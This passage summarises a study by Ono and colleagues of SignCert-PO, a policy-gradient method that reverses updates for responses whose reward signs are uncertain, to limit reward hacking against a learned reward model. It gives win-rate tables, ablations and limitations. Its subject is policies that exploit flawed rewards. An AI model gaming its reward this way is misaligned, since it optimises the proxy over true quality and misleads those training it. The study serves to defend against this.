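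At each training step, the algorithm samples $K$ responses per prompt, scores them, and computes their radii from features the reward model has already produced. It sets $\epsilon$ to a chosen quantile $q$ of the radii in the batch, multiplies the advantages, and takes an ordinary policy-gradient step. This reverses the updates for a fraction $q$ of the responses. The extra computation takes almost no time.

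#### Results with learned rewards

Ono and colleagues used a strong "gold" model instead of human judges to label pairs of responses. A smaller reward model learned from those labels and supplied the training signal. The table gives the gold model's judgement of win rates (%) against reference responses. Dr. GRPO is the same method without the multiplier. BSPO and AdvPO are earlier methods against reward hacking.

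| Task and policy | Before RL | Dr. GRPO | BSPO | AdvPO | SignCert-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, Pythia 1B | 15.7 | 21.0 | 40.4 | 47.0 | 60.0 |
| TL;DR, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3 | 66.9 | 78.3 | 58.1 | 66.0 |
| TL;DR, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2 | 63.6 | 50.0 | 69.1 | 72.0 |
| TL;DR, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6 | 89.9 | 63.1 | 90.0 | 91.2 |
| AlpacaFarm, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8 | 26.9 | 31.3 | 36.0 | 48.6 |
| AlpacaFarm, Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9 | 42.3 | 43.8 | 48.6 | 50.8 |

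SignCert-PO did best in five of the six settings, though its lead was within the noise for the 3-billion-parameter models. On AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, Dr. GRPO, unlike SignCert-PO, made both models worse than they were before reinforcement learning.

Much of SignCert-PO's 39-point gain over Dr. GRPO on Pythia 1B comes from avoiding a late collapse. At its best point during training, Dr. GRPO reached 55.8%, against 62.1% for SignCert-PO. Stopping there would have recovered most of the difference, but in practice finding that point requires a reliable measure of true quality.

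As the theory predicts, the share of responses whose advantage had a different sign under the gold model grew during training with Dr. GRPO and stayed substantially lower with SignCert-PO. The radius also predicted which signs would stay the same under random changes to the whole reward model, with a rank correlation of 0.72, although it was derived by considering only the last layer.

The feature vectors matter less than the formula suggests. A version that Ono and colleagues based only on the size of the advantage scored 54.3% on Pythia 1B, against 60.0% for the full method. Most of the improvement therefore comes from giving less weight to responses that scored close to the group mean. GRPO does the opposite when it divides by the standard deviation. Two responses with scores of 1.00 and 1.01 get advantages of −1 and +1, the same as if the scores had been 0 and 10.

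SignCert-PO doesn't replace the KL penalty. With a penalty weight of 0.001, the gold reward collapsed with and without the method. Its results also depend heavily on $q$. On Pythia 1B, $q=0.1$ gave a win rate of 20%, no better than Dr. GRPO. The best setting was 0.4, which reverses the updates for 40% of responses. When the reward model had trained on 20 times as many preference pairs and begun to overfit, SignCert-PO did worse than Dr. GRPO at every $q$ tried. Ono and colleagues chose each method's settings by the gold model's win rate on the evaluation prompts. A developer without a gold model would need another way to choose $q$.
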